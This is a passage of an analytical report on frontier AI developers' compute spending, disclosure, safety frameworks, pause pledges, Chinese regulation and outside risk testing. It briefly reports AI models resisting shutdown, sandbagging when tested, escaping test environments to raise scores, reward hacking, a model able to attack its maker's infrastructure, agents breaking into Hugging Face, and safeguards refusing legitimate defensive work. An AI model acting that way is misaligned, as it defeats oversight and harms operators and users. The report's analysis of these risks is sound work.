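SpaceX has renamed its AI segment "Super Intelligence", according to *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026). A segment's name, like a department's, is weak evidence of a company's aim, but this one fits the aim that Musk stated in 2023. The segment accounted for $16.4 billion of the $19.6 billion that SpaceX invested in the third quarter.

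Much of that is for other companies' AI. The segment earned $7.0 billion from what SpaceX calls solutions and infrastructure and $0.5 billion from advertising. According to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026), SpaceX attributes the growth mainly to new cloud contracts, its purchase of the coding company Cursor and wider use of Grok. It doesn't give separate figures for the three. Anthropic said in May that it would use all the capacity of Colossus 1, SpaceX's first large AI data centre, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips.

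Those chips count twice, once as SpaceX's capital spending and again as Anthropic's commitments. The same is true of Amazon, which has built a very large cluster of its own Trainium chips for Anthropic, and of Google and Microsoft. Adding up the "Capital spending" and "Compute" columns would therefore overstate how much hardware there is. It would also credit the companies that supply Anthropic's computing power with Anthropic's effort to build AGI.

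Anthropic warned investors that its cloud suppliers, which are also its shareholders, customers and competitors, could put their own needs first and could learn about its strategy from the compute it orders. Anthropic Direct is meant to make the company less dependent on them, although its financing partners include Google and Amazon.

Meta's investment is the easiest to interpret among the large companies, because it has mostly built data centres for itself. It invested $34.9 billion in the third quarter, more than half its revenue, and its free cash flow (what remains after investment) fell from $10.6 billion a year earlier to minus $2.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). A $9.9 billion legal settlement over teenagers' mental health, unrelated to AI, also reduced its profit. Some of the investment goes into servers that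 choose advertisements and videos, and Meta doesn't publish the share spent on training AI.

Meta has not taken the lead despite spending on this scale. In the results, Zuckerberg calls Muse Wonder "our first frontier model" (Meta, 2026), more than two years after he began saying that Meta was building general intelligence.

It is even harder to tell how much of Microsoft's total goes to Suleyman's division. About two thirds of Microsoft's investment in the last quarter of 2025 went on short-lived equipment, mainly processors, but most of those run its cloud, including OpenAI's models. The only firm figure for the division is that it trained MAI-1-preview in 2025 on about 15,000 H100s, Nvidia's standard AI chip of 2023.

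### What the Chinese companies disclose

Zhipu publishes more about its money than any other Chinese start-up, because the Hong Kong exchange requires it to. In Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Completion of Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026), it explains how it will spend the HK$31.4 billion it raised in July, just after Tang Jie's letter about the "Touch High" plan:

| Use | Share | Approximate amount |
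|---|---|---|
| Research and development, including compute | 55% | HK$17.3bn ($2.2bn) |
| Business expansion, investments and acquisitions | 15% | HK$4.7bn ($0.6bn) |
| Working capital, debts and general purposes | 30% | HK$9.4bn ($1.2bn) |

Research gets most of the money, as Tang implied, but only just over half. The research part closely matches the four lines of work in his letter. This makes the plan more credible, because a regulator now has a record of it and Zhipu has to report how it spends the proceeds. But the company gives no separate sum for safety research. If Tang's ten billion for interpretability is in yuan, that alone would take up well over half of the research money.

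Zhipu listed on 8 January, and by 30 June it had spent all HK$3.4 billion of the listing proceeds meant for research, or nearly HK$600 million a month. It expects the new money to last until the end of 2027, which allows nearly HK$1 billion a month for research. The whole research allocation is about what Anthropic spent on compute every five weeks in the second quarter.

MiniMax's accounts need the same correction as Anthropic's. Its 2025 net loss of $1.9 billion came largely from the rising value of preferred shares that investors held before the listing. MiniMax puts its adjusted loss, which excludes this, at $251 million, still more than three times its revenue.

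DeepSeek and Moonshot have no public shareholders and publish no accounts. If press reports are right, two funding rounds in 2026 made DeepSeek by far the richest of the four Chinese start-ups. The best-known figure for Moonshot comes from an internal letter Yang Zhilin wrote at the end of 2025, which Chinese journalists obtained.

ByteDance is the most important gap, since it may well have more AI chips than any other company in China. A widely repeated figure for its planned spending in 2026, 160 billion yuan, comes from a single Financial Times article of 23 December 2025, which relied on people familiar with the plans. They said about 85 billion yuan would go on AI processors. Reuters and many others credited the Financial Times when they repeated the number, but later articles often did not, so the figure appeared to have several independent sources.

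Actual spending may also differ from what was planned in December. A year earlier, the Financial Times reported that ByteDance planned to spend about $12 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, while Reuters reported more than $20 billion in total planned capital spending, so both could have been right. ByteDance hasn't published a figure that would confirm either.

### How outsiders estimate training compute

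Few labs publish the number of arithmetic operations that went into a model. For an open-weight model, outsiders can often estimate it from two numbers in the technical report:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter per token. To process one token, a model multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations. Working backwards to calculate how each parameter should change takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations.

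"Active" matters because most large models are now mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Zhipu's GLM-5, released in February 2026, has 744 billion parameters but uses only 40 billion at a time. According to its technical report, Zhipu trained it on 28.5 trillion tokens. So:

6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (28.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations

Someone who used the total number of parameters by mistake would get an answer almost 19 times too high. The same calculation for two older models gives somewhat less:

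| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| GLM-5 (2026) | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10²⁴ |

We can check the formula against DeepSeek V3 because DeepSeek also published how long its chips ran. Pre-training took 2.66 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. Dividing the formula's operation count by that time gives about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip. That is roughly a third of the H800's top speed in 16-bit arithmetic, a normal rate for a large training run. Both numbers could still be wrong, but DeepSeek would have had to make them up to be consistent with each other.

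At the same rate, GLM-5's training run would have taken about 5.5 million chip-hours, or 23 days on 10,000 chips. It would have cost about $11 million at $2 per chip-hour, the price DeepSeek used in its calculation. That is about 2% of the 3.2 billion yuan (roughly $450 million) that Zhipu spent on research and development in 2025.

The estimate leaves out the following:

- **Experiments and failed runs.** Researchers try out designs on small models, and large runs sometimes fail and have to start again. DeepSeek warned that its famous figure of $5.6 million for V3 excluded earlier research and experiments. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on work of this kind, not on the final training of the models it released.
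- **Reinforcement learning.** A model generates many attempts at each problem, and developers rarely say how many tokens this involves. MiniMax did it for its M1 model in 2025 with 512 H800 chips in three weeks, at a cost of about $0.5 million. DeepSeek later spent more than 10% as much on post-training V3.2 as on pre-training. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed about equal amounts of compute for the two.
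- **Other models' work.** Developers use existing models to write training data. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If that is true, part of what went into their models was compute that Anthropic paid for.

The formula was therefore a better guide to a model's total cost in 2023 than it is now. If a lab uses as much reinforcement learning as xAI said it did, the formula covers at most half of the final training run. It is still a good way to compare how much pre-training different models had.

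Developers of closed models don't publish parameter or token counts, so outsiders have to estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the length of the run and an assumed rate of use. Each of these may be a guess. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 was about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, more than 70 times the figure for GLM-5, but such an estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

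### Why Chinese totals are so uncertain

The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia responded with weaker chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and then, in 2023, the H800. Both exchanged data with other chips more slowly than the originals. The US banned sales of both to China in October 2023, and Nvidia brought out the H20. The US blocked the H20 in April 2025, allowed it again that summer, and agreed in December to let Nvidia sell the much stronger H200, but by then the Chinese government was discouraging purchases.

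As a result, a Chinese lab may own several generations of Nvidia chips, some bought before a ban, along with Chinese ones. The number of chips is a poor measure of the lab's computing power. An H20 does about 150 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and an H100 nearly 1,000 trillion, so 100,000 H20s have about the training speed of 15,000 H100s. The H20 has more memory, however, and is good at running finished models, so a lab reported to have 100,000 Nvidia chips could be using them to train models or to run a chatbot.

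Huawei's Ascend chips are the main domestic alternative. The Ascend 910C's specifications are not far behind the H100's, but its software is less mature, and Chinese factories have struggled to produce enough chips and memory. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried and failed to train a model on Ascend chips, and had gone back to Nvidia's for training. Chinese labs have since had more than a year to improve, so this is weak evidence about what they can do now.

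Zhipu has more reason than most to use Chinese chips, because the US government put it on a trade blacklist in January 2025. The company's July filing mentions repaying loans for a "strategic reserve of computing resources" and managing "heterogeneous" infrastructure, which means a mixture of chips, but it doesn't name the chips.

Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. US controls cover the export of chips, so a Chinese company has generally been able to use banned chips remotely if they are in a country such as Malaysia and have a non-Chinese owner. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in South-East Asia. DeepSeek was an exception because it had stocked up on Nvidia chips early.

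Renting distorts every method of counting chips. The chips ByteDance rents in Malaysia appear in Malaysia's imports, not China's, and in the landlord's capital spending, not ByteDance's. Counting only hardware inside China would underestimate how many chips ByteDance uses, and assuming that Chinese companies use everything in Malaysia would overestimate it. Smuggled chips, over which American prosecutors have brought several cases, don't appear in any of these figures.

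The companies can't be relied on to correct the record either. A lab that uses smuggled chips won't advertise them, and a lab that rents legally may worry that publicity would lead Washington to close the loophole. Reporting a low figure also makes a lab's engineers look good, as happened when DeepSeek's $5.6 million was widely quoted. The export controls have probably reduced Chinese compute by a large amount, but they have also removed much of the evidence needed to measure the reduction.

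### The gap in capability

The labs differ much more in resources than in results. On 3 December 2026, Sebastian Raschka calculated from the Artificial Analysis index that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public closed models, and that Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind.

Epoch AI found a wider gap in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (16 October 2026), but it measured only cybersecurity. The two results don't conflict, because a developer can tune a model for popular general benchmarks, and the model may still do less well on specialised tasks that fewer people test.

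Both comparisons are between open-weight and closed models, so they only approximate the gap between China and the United States. The best open-weight models are Chinese, but ByteDance's strongest models are closed and so aren't in the open-weight group. The comparisons also leave out unreleased American models, so the true gap is probably larger.

Moonshot can stay within a few months of companies that spend much more, partly because Chinese teams can quickly copy a proven method, as Yao Shunyu points out. Followers can skip most of the failed experiments, which use much of the compute. They may also learn directly from the leaders' models, as Anthropic alleges. American companies also spend a great deal on serving customers, which doesn't make their models smarter.

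A follower's advantages would shrink if it caught up, because it would then have to pay for its own failed experiments. They would also shrink if the leaders stopped releasing their best models. A three-month gap is therefore good evidence that Moonshot can build today's AI, but much weaker evidence that it could reach AGI first.

### Who discloses what

Researchers at Stanford and other universities score AI developers on how much they publish about their models. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Companies disclosed least about training data and compute, the information most needed to fill the gaps in this section's table.

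| Company | Model | Score | Who prepared the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 46 | The index team |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | 39 | Amazon |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 32 | The index team |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 31 | Meta |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 26 | The index team |
| SpaceXAI (then xAI) | Grok 3 | 14 | The index team |
| Microsoft, ByteDance, Zhipu, Moonshot AI, MiniMax | – | Not scored | – |

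The fall in the average score exaggerates how much more secretive companies have become, because in 2025 the researchers made some of the questions harder and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, which scored below the average. Meta's decline from 60 the year before is still real enough to worry about. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) records that Meta also sent in its own report, which gave it a chance to add information that the researchers couldn't have found.

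xAI's 14 is among the lowest scores in the index's history. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, xAI shared nothing about the data behind its models, their risks or what it did to reduce those risks.

A lab can release a model's parameters without disclosing much about how it made the model. DeepSeek and Alibaba let anyone download their models, but both scored lower on transparency than Anthropic, which doesn't offer its models for download. DeepSeek's technical reports are unusually good on design and chip-hours, but they give few details about where the training data came from.

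Customers seem to make more difference. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the four companies that sell only to other businesses scored about five times as high as the rest for disclosing what goes into a model. IBM came first with 95 points. A bank that buys a model may insist on knowing what was in its training data, while few chatbot users ask. The big American labs scored in the middle. The researchers suspect these labs want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little to gain from a high one.

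Every model in the 2025 index is now out of date. Anthropic has since had to publish its compute costs and contracts in order to sell shares. It disclosed totals for the company because investors wanted to know what it would owe. Anthropic has no comparable legal reason to disclose how much compute went into any particular Claude model.

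## What the labs promise and disclose about safety

Most leading American developers have published rules for handling dangerous AI, but most leading Chinese ones haven't. Anthropic and Meta, along with OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have weakened their promises to stop if the danger becomes too great.

This section relies mainly on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. The institute, a nonprofit, organised the campaign against Anthropic's share sale in November, so its index should be read with some care.

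### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework is a published document in which a developer states which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The index divides a framework into four parts, following SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates these documents.

| Part | What the developer sets out | Weakness the reviewers found |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Which dangers it considers, and how each could lead to harm | Narrow definitions of danger, with no account of how the company chose them |
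| Risk analysis and evaluation | The tests it runs and the thresholds that trigger a response | Thresholds that rarely contain numbers |
| Risk treatment | The safeguards it adds once a model crosses a threshold | Requirements that the company may relax if competitors don't have them |
| Risk governance | Who decides, and who checks the decision | Executives who can overrule safety staff, and few independent audits |

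Anthropic went through these steps in May 2025. It had set a threshold for models that could substantially help someone with basic technical training make weapons, such as biological weapons. Its tests couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, so it released the model with stronger safeguards. The main advantage of setting the rules beforehand is that a company can act before it has proof that a model is dangerous.

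By June 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) had safety frameworks, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Mistral did not. Microsoft and Amazon, which are not in the index, published theirs in February 2025.

A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, so having one is no longer much evidence of goodwill in the United States. xAI's framework, for example, contains some useful thresholds, but the reviewers called them "effectively non-binding". They found no procedure connecting the thresholds to decisions about releasing a model, and no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

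The better frameworks have a similar but milder problem. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and Meta's board has no stated power over model releases. Anthropic's framework, the most detailed, names an officer responsible for the policy and provides for outsiders to check whether the company has followed its procedures.

### How the index arrives at a score

The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, mostly from public documents. They also sent the companies a survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Zhipu answered. Seven outside reviewers then graded the companies.

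| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
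| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The calculation has four steps:

1. Each reviewer gives a company one letter for each domain in his or her area of expertise, and decides how much each indicator should count.
2. The letters become numbers on the American university scale, where an A is 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F zero. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus takes off 0.3.
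3. The average of the reviewers' numbers is the company's score for the domain.
4. The average of the six domain scores is the overall score.

Anthropic's six letter grades convert to 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55 rather than 2.66, probably because of rounding. The institute seems to round down when it converts scores to letters, since it gives Anthropic a C+ although 2.66 is much closer to a B-. This would also explain why OpenAI, with 2.28, gets a C on the scorecard, although the accompanying text gives it a C+.

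Small differences in the scores therefore mean little. Zhipu and Alibaba are practically tied, and xAI failed by 0.05. The gaps between Google DeepMind and Meta, and between Meta and the Chinese companies, are much larger.

The leaders are ahead partly because they disclose more. Anthropic is the only one of the nine companies that publishes both its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives its chatbot) and a specification of how its models should behave. OpenAI publishes a specification, xAI publishes some of its prompts, and the other six publish neither.

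Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy. Whistleblowers may be the only people who can tell outsiders that a company is ignoring its framework. Meta shared details of its policy in the survey, but the reviewers marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stops a former employee from criticising it.

Even the leaders leave large gaps in their testing. None of the nine companies ran a human uplift trial on the flagship model that the index assessed. Such a trial compares how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model. Almost none had independent experts review their safety evaluations. Only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing related to its internal use of a model, and it admitted that the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. This matters a great deal for recursive self-improvement, because a model that helps to build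 its successor could do so before the public or any outside tester has seen it.

### Plans for controlling AGI

The existential-safety domain bears most directly on companies that aim to build AGI. It covers a company's strategy for avoiding catastrophe, its monitoring of models that its own staff use, its technical safety research, and its support for outside researchers. No company scored above a D+, and six of the nine failed.

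According to the reviewers, even Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had "no explicit safety strategy". They scored above the rest because they do more research and help outsiders to do it. One reviewer considered Anthropic's measures "sensible but entirely inadequate". Meta failed too, though the reviewers noted that it had started to engage with the most serious risks.

The reviewers were hardest on Chinese companies for leaving the problem to the state, and described deferring entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity". Tang Jie promised money for safety research at Zhipu in a July letter, but it came a month too late for this edition.

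Spending on interpretability might not have satisfied every reviewer anyway. One argued that interpretability can't be the main safety strategy because "detection is not prevention". Finding out from a model's internal workings that it intends to deceive people doesn't stop it from doing so. Another objection was that looking inside a model ignores the setting in which people use it.

The first of these is right that detection doesn't fix a problem by itself, but detection still helps if somebody acts on it by retraining the model, restricting it or switching it off. In the most serious case, a company would have to stop development, which several once promised to do.

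### Promises to pause

Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, committed it to pausing if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced this with a promise to consider a pause, depending partly on what competitors are doing.

Anthropic's reason was that if it alone stopped, less careful developers would take the lead. It gives the same reason for developing frontier AI in the first place.

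The other companies made similar changes:

- **OpenAI** said in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change, and to make it only if this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.
- **Google DeepMind** has "effectively voided" the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, in the institute's words. It has argued that such rules do much less good if only some developers follow them.
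- **Meta** said in February 2025 that it would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk it couldn't reduce. The reviewers found that it, too, had since retreated.

One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist on the panel, said companies had once promised to release new systems only with adequate safety measures, but now planned to release them "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The Future of Life Institute published his comment with the results.

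The companies' position has some merit. A promise to stop alone was always hard to believe, and it would be harder to believe now that Anthropic owes hundreds of billions of dollars for compute. A company might keep a promise to stop if others do. Arms-control treaties work this way, and few people think less of a government for refusing to disarm by itself.

In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, within days of each other, endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. The institute points out that a pause depends on several well-funded companies in the United States, China and elsewhere stopping at the same time under the same verifiable terms. Treaties define what each side must do and how the others can check. No company has agreed to go first or defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would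 judge whether those conditions were met, so each can still cite the others as its reason to continue.

### What Chinese companies have signed

Zhipu was one of 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. The signatories promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

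Zhipu still had no framework 16 months after the deadline, and neither did Mistral, a French company that also signed. A company's promise to stop if it crosses a threshold has no content until it has set thresholds.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed a separate set of commitments organised by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body. They agreed to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour, protect their data and infrastructure, be more transparent and study the risks of advanced systems. Much of this overlaps with the Seoul text, but it doesn't oblige companies to publish a safety framework or to stop when a model reaches a risk threshold.

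The index gives companies without frameworks a little credit for signing such commitments. One reviewer dismissed them as "generic and used only as a reference".

### Rules in China

Chinese developers have made fewer voluntary promises partly because they face more compulsory rules. Since 2023 a company has had to file its algorithms and pass a security assessment before it offers a chatbot to the public. Other rules require it to label AI-generated content and keep records of where its training data came from. Unlike breaking a voluntary framework, breaking these rules can bring penalties that include fines of up to 50 million yuan ($7 million) or 5% of turnover, removal from app stores and, in some cases, prison.

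But the rules mostly address other dangers. In a summary of Chinese law, the institute told the reviewers that no binding national rule or standard explicitly deals with the risks of frontier AI. The 2023 measures also exempt systems that a company doesn't offer to the public. A lab could therefore obey every rule and still train a model for internal use that builds its own successor.

Graylin and colleagues found in July that officials worried mainly about information security and politically sensitive content, not about AI escaping human control. They also report that Chinese labs generally treat safety as a compliance matter, not as research for its own sake. An earlier issue of AI Safety in China described a report by a major state-affiliated think tank that accepted that AGI could escape control but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon.

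That may be changing. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, released a new version of its governance framework on 14 September 2026, drafted with research institutes and companies under the direction of the country's internet regulator. One of the five principles in the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is to prevent loss of control and ensure that AI always remains under human control ("确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下").

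The preface warns that AI already shows signs of accelerating through recursive self-improvement, and that people might be unable to predict or control its speed and direction. A box describes models that refused to shut down, deliberately performed worse when they noticed a test, or broke out of a test environment and into real systems to raise their scores. TC260 criticizes closed models as well as open ones, because outsiders can't easily audit a closed model's safeguards.

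The same document calls promoting innovation the first priority. It isn't law, but Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar, said in an interview carried by 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought the previous version could preview technical standards and possibly regulations. Chinese officials have described the danger of losing control in some detail but haven't yet told companies what they must do about it.

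### What has changed since June 2026

SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, examined 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for only 31 of them (3.6%), and just nine of those had results by launch day, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run tests privately. The percentage is also a harsh measure, because it gives a minor variant from 2022 the same weight as a flagship from 2026, but nine models out of 857 with results at launch is still very few.

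Several companies have since become more cautious, mostly about hacking. In August, Zhipu delayed releasing the parameters of GLM-5.3 and limited its most sensitive hacking features to vetted security partners. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, as saying that to his knowledge no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

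A delay gives defenders time to fix their software, but Zhipu acknowledged that it can't control what people do to the model afterward, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Axios also gives an example of the opposite risk, that safeguards can hinder defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face investigated with Zhipu's older GLM-5.2 because the safeguards on American models made them refuse to help.

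Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that in October Moonshot curbed the use of its Kimi models for cyberattacks. The newsletter also covered DeepSeek's work on reward hacking, in which an agent finds a way to score well without doing the task.

DeepSeek went further around the beginning of December, when it published a policy for managing systemic risks. The policy sets out how DeepSeek will assess threats from more powerful models and tightens the safety requirements for releasing its most advanced ones, according to Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, an article in the state-run Global Times. The index's finding that DeepSeek has no framework is therefore out of date. The policy could also conflict with Liang's reported promise to give the public the same models that DeepSeek uses internally, because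 it might require DeepSeek to withhold some of them.

MiniMax has restricted its new M4 model after finding in its own tests that M4 could attack the company's infrastructure. Ma reports that the public version lacks some abilities, which MiniMax will offer only to a limited set of Chinese research institutions.

In October, ByteDance's Seed laboratory created a department for alignment and preparedness under Yan Lin. Its remit includes keeping agents within the limits that people set for them and addressing chemical, biological and nuclear risks, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026). ByteDance had reportedly formed a top-level department for "data and safety" in August, but the work that TechNode describes is mostly finding, cleaning and generating training data.

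Seed advertised for ten researchers, promised the department computing resources comparable to those of its frontier-model teams, and said it would seek independent testing (AsiaOne, *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive*, 2026). CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, estimate that the main Chinese developers each have only five to ten people working on alignment and reducing harm, so ten hires would be substantial by that standard, even if the number seems small for a company of ByteDance's size. They run a safety community in China and are looking for funding, which gives them a reason to stress the shortage, but they also talk to the labs' employees. The promise of computing power probably matters more than the ten jobs, if ByteDance keeps it when chips are scarce.

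### Objections to the index

The most obvious objection is that the index rewards companies for publishing, so a lab with careless staff and impressive documents would outscore one with excellent private safeguards. The institute concedes much of this, writing that companies control what they disclose, that poor transparency is hard to tell apart from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are true. It says it chose indicators for which outsiders could find meaningful differences, which leaves out important matters such as how well a company protects its models from theft.

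The bias doesn't explain the whole ranking. If we drop the information-sharing domain and average the other five letter grades, the order stays the same, except that Alibaba moves ahead of Zhipu. But several of those five domains also depend on published documents. Current harms, which covers benchmark results and known incidents, depends on them least. Zhipu and Alibaba each got a C- in that domain, while Meta got a D- and xAI got an F. So the index is better evidence that Chinese companies say little about safety than that their products are more harmful.

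A second objection concerns who runs it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and that the panel includes prominent researchers who share its worries. Two of the 37 indicators also reward companies for cooperating with the institute's own projects, one for answering its survey and the other for endorsing an October 2025 statement it organised, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

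The institute replies that the reviewers are independent experts without conflicts of interest, that they grade against absolute standards, and that it publishes the evidence they used. It keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much they disagreed. A panel of worried experts probably gives lower grades than a more relaxed one would, especially for existential safety. It is less clear that their worries lead them to favour any particular company, since Anthropic came first and the institute was campaigning against it four months later.

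Mistral objects that the index penalises open-weight models. It told Axios that its customers can build in whatever safety controls they need, and that a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk. The objection is fair for some indicators, such as the one on stopping users from training away a model's safeguards, which no open-weight developer can fully satisfy. But it doesn't explain why Mistral has no framework. A company can publish its tests and thresholds whether or not it publishes its model's parameters, and DeepSeek, which is at least as committed to openness, has now published a risk policy.

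The Chinese companies have a better excuse for their silence, because they answer to regulators more than to the public. The institute accepts that this may partly explain it. It gave the reviewers a summary of Chinese rules for each domain, and one of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Some of the people Graylin and colleagues spoke to also said that American chip controls leave Chinese labs with less computing power for safety tests. That could excuse a shortage of tests, but not a failure to write down what would make a company stop, which takes hardly any computing power.

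Chinese companies face stricter rules on content, data and labelling than most American ones, so the argument about regulators works well in those areas. It is weak on loss of control because no binding Chinese rule covers it, and a company that leaves AGI safety to the government is for now relying on a document that the government doesn't enforce.

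## What outside tests of the models have found

Outside testers have generally found that the leading Chinese models are less capable than the best American ones and easier to misuse than Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT models. The testers know much less about whether any company's models might escape human control.

These tests matter most for companies that publish little about safety. Axios reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the Future of Life Institute's survey. But Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral release the parameters of many of their models, so outsiders can examine those models.

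*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers can check whether an open-weight model behaves as its developer says, study its internal workings, and attack it with the same tools that real attackers would use. They can do this without permission, but they need enough hardware to run the model. Even at half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about 18 H100 chips. In practice, only governments, companies and well-funded research groups can run the largest models themselves.

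A good test result is also less reassuring for an open-weight model. Users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and Tse and colleagues note that even retraining on harmless data can accidentally weaken them. A test of the safeguards shows only how the model behaves as downloaded. A determined attacker is limited mostly by the model's abilities, so Tse and colleagues want developers to act on earlier signs of danger before an open release than before a closed one. Staff at Zhipu helped write this advice with Concordia AI, which runs the broadest set of tests in China.

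### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Concordia AI launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform with a report on the third quarter of 2025. The report covered models from 15 developers around the world and four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* summarises the results.

Each model gets two scores. The capability score measures how well it performs tasks that could help someone cause harm, such as finding a way to exploit a software flaw. The safety score measures how reliably it refuses harmful requests and resists jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safeguards. The risk index combines the two, rising as a model becomes more capable and falling as its safeguards improve. A very capable model that nearly always refuses harmful requests can therefore have a lower index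 than a weaker model that seldom refuses them.

This is why the GPT and Claude models, among the most capable in the world, came out as low risk:

| Models | Developer | Risk index over the year to the third quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, Claude | OpenAI, Anthropic | Low and stable for all four risks |
| DeepSeek, Qwen, MiniMax | DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax | Rose and then fell for cyber, biological and chemical risks |
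| Grok | xAI | Rose sharply for loss of control |
| Hunyuan | Tencent | Rose steeply for biological risk |

The highest index reached by any model rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. Much of the increase came from reasoning models, which scored far higher than other models on capability but about the same on safety.

The individual tests show how uneven the safeguards were:

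| Test | Models that did well | Models that did badly |
|---|---|---|
| StrongReject (31 kinds of jailbreak) | 40% scored above 80 | 20% scored below 60 |
| SciKnowEval (harmful biology questions) | 40% refused more than 80% of them | 35% refused fewer than half |
| SOSBench-Bio (harmful biology questions) | 15% refused more than 80% | 35% refused fewer than 20% |
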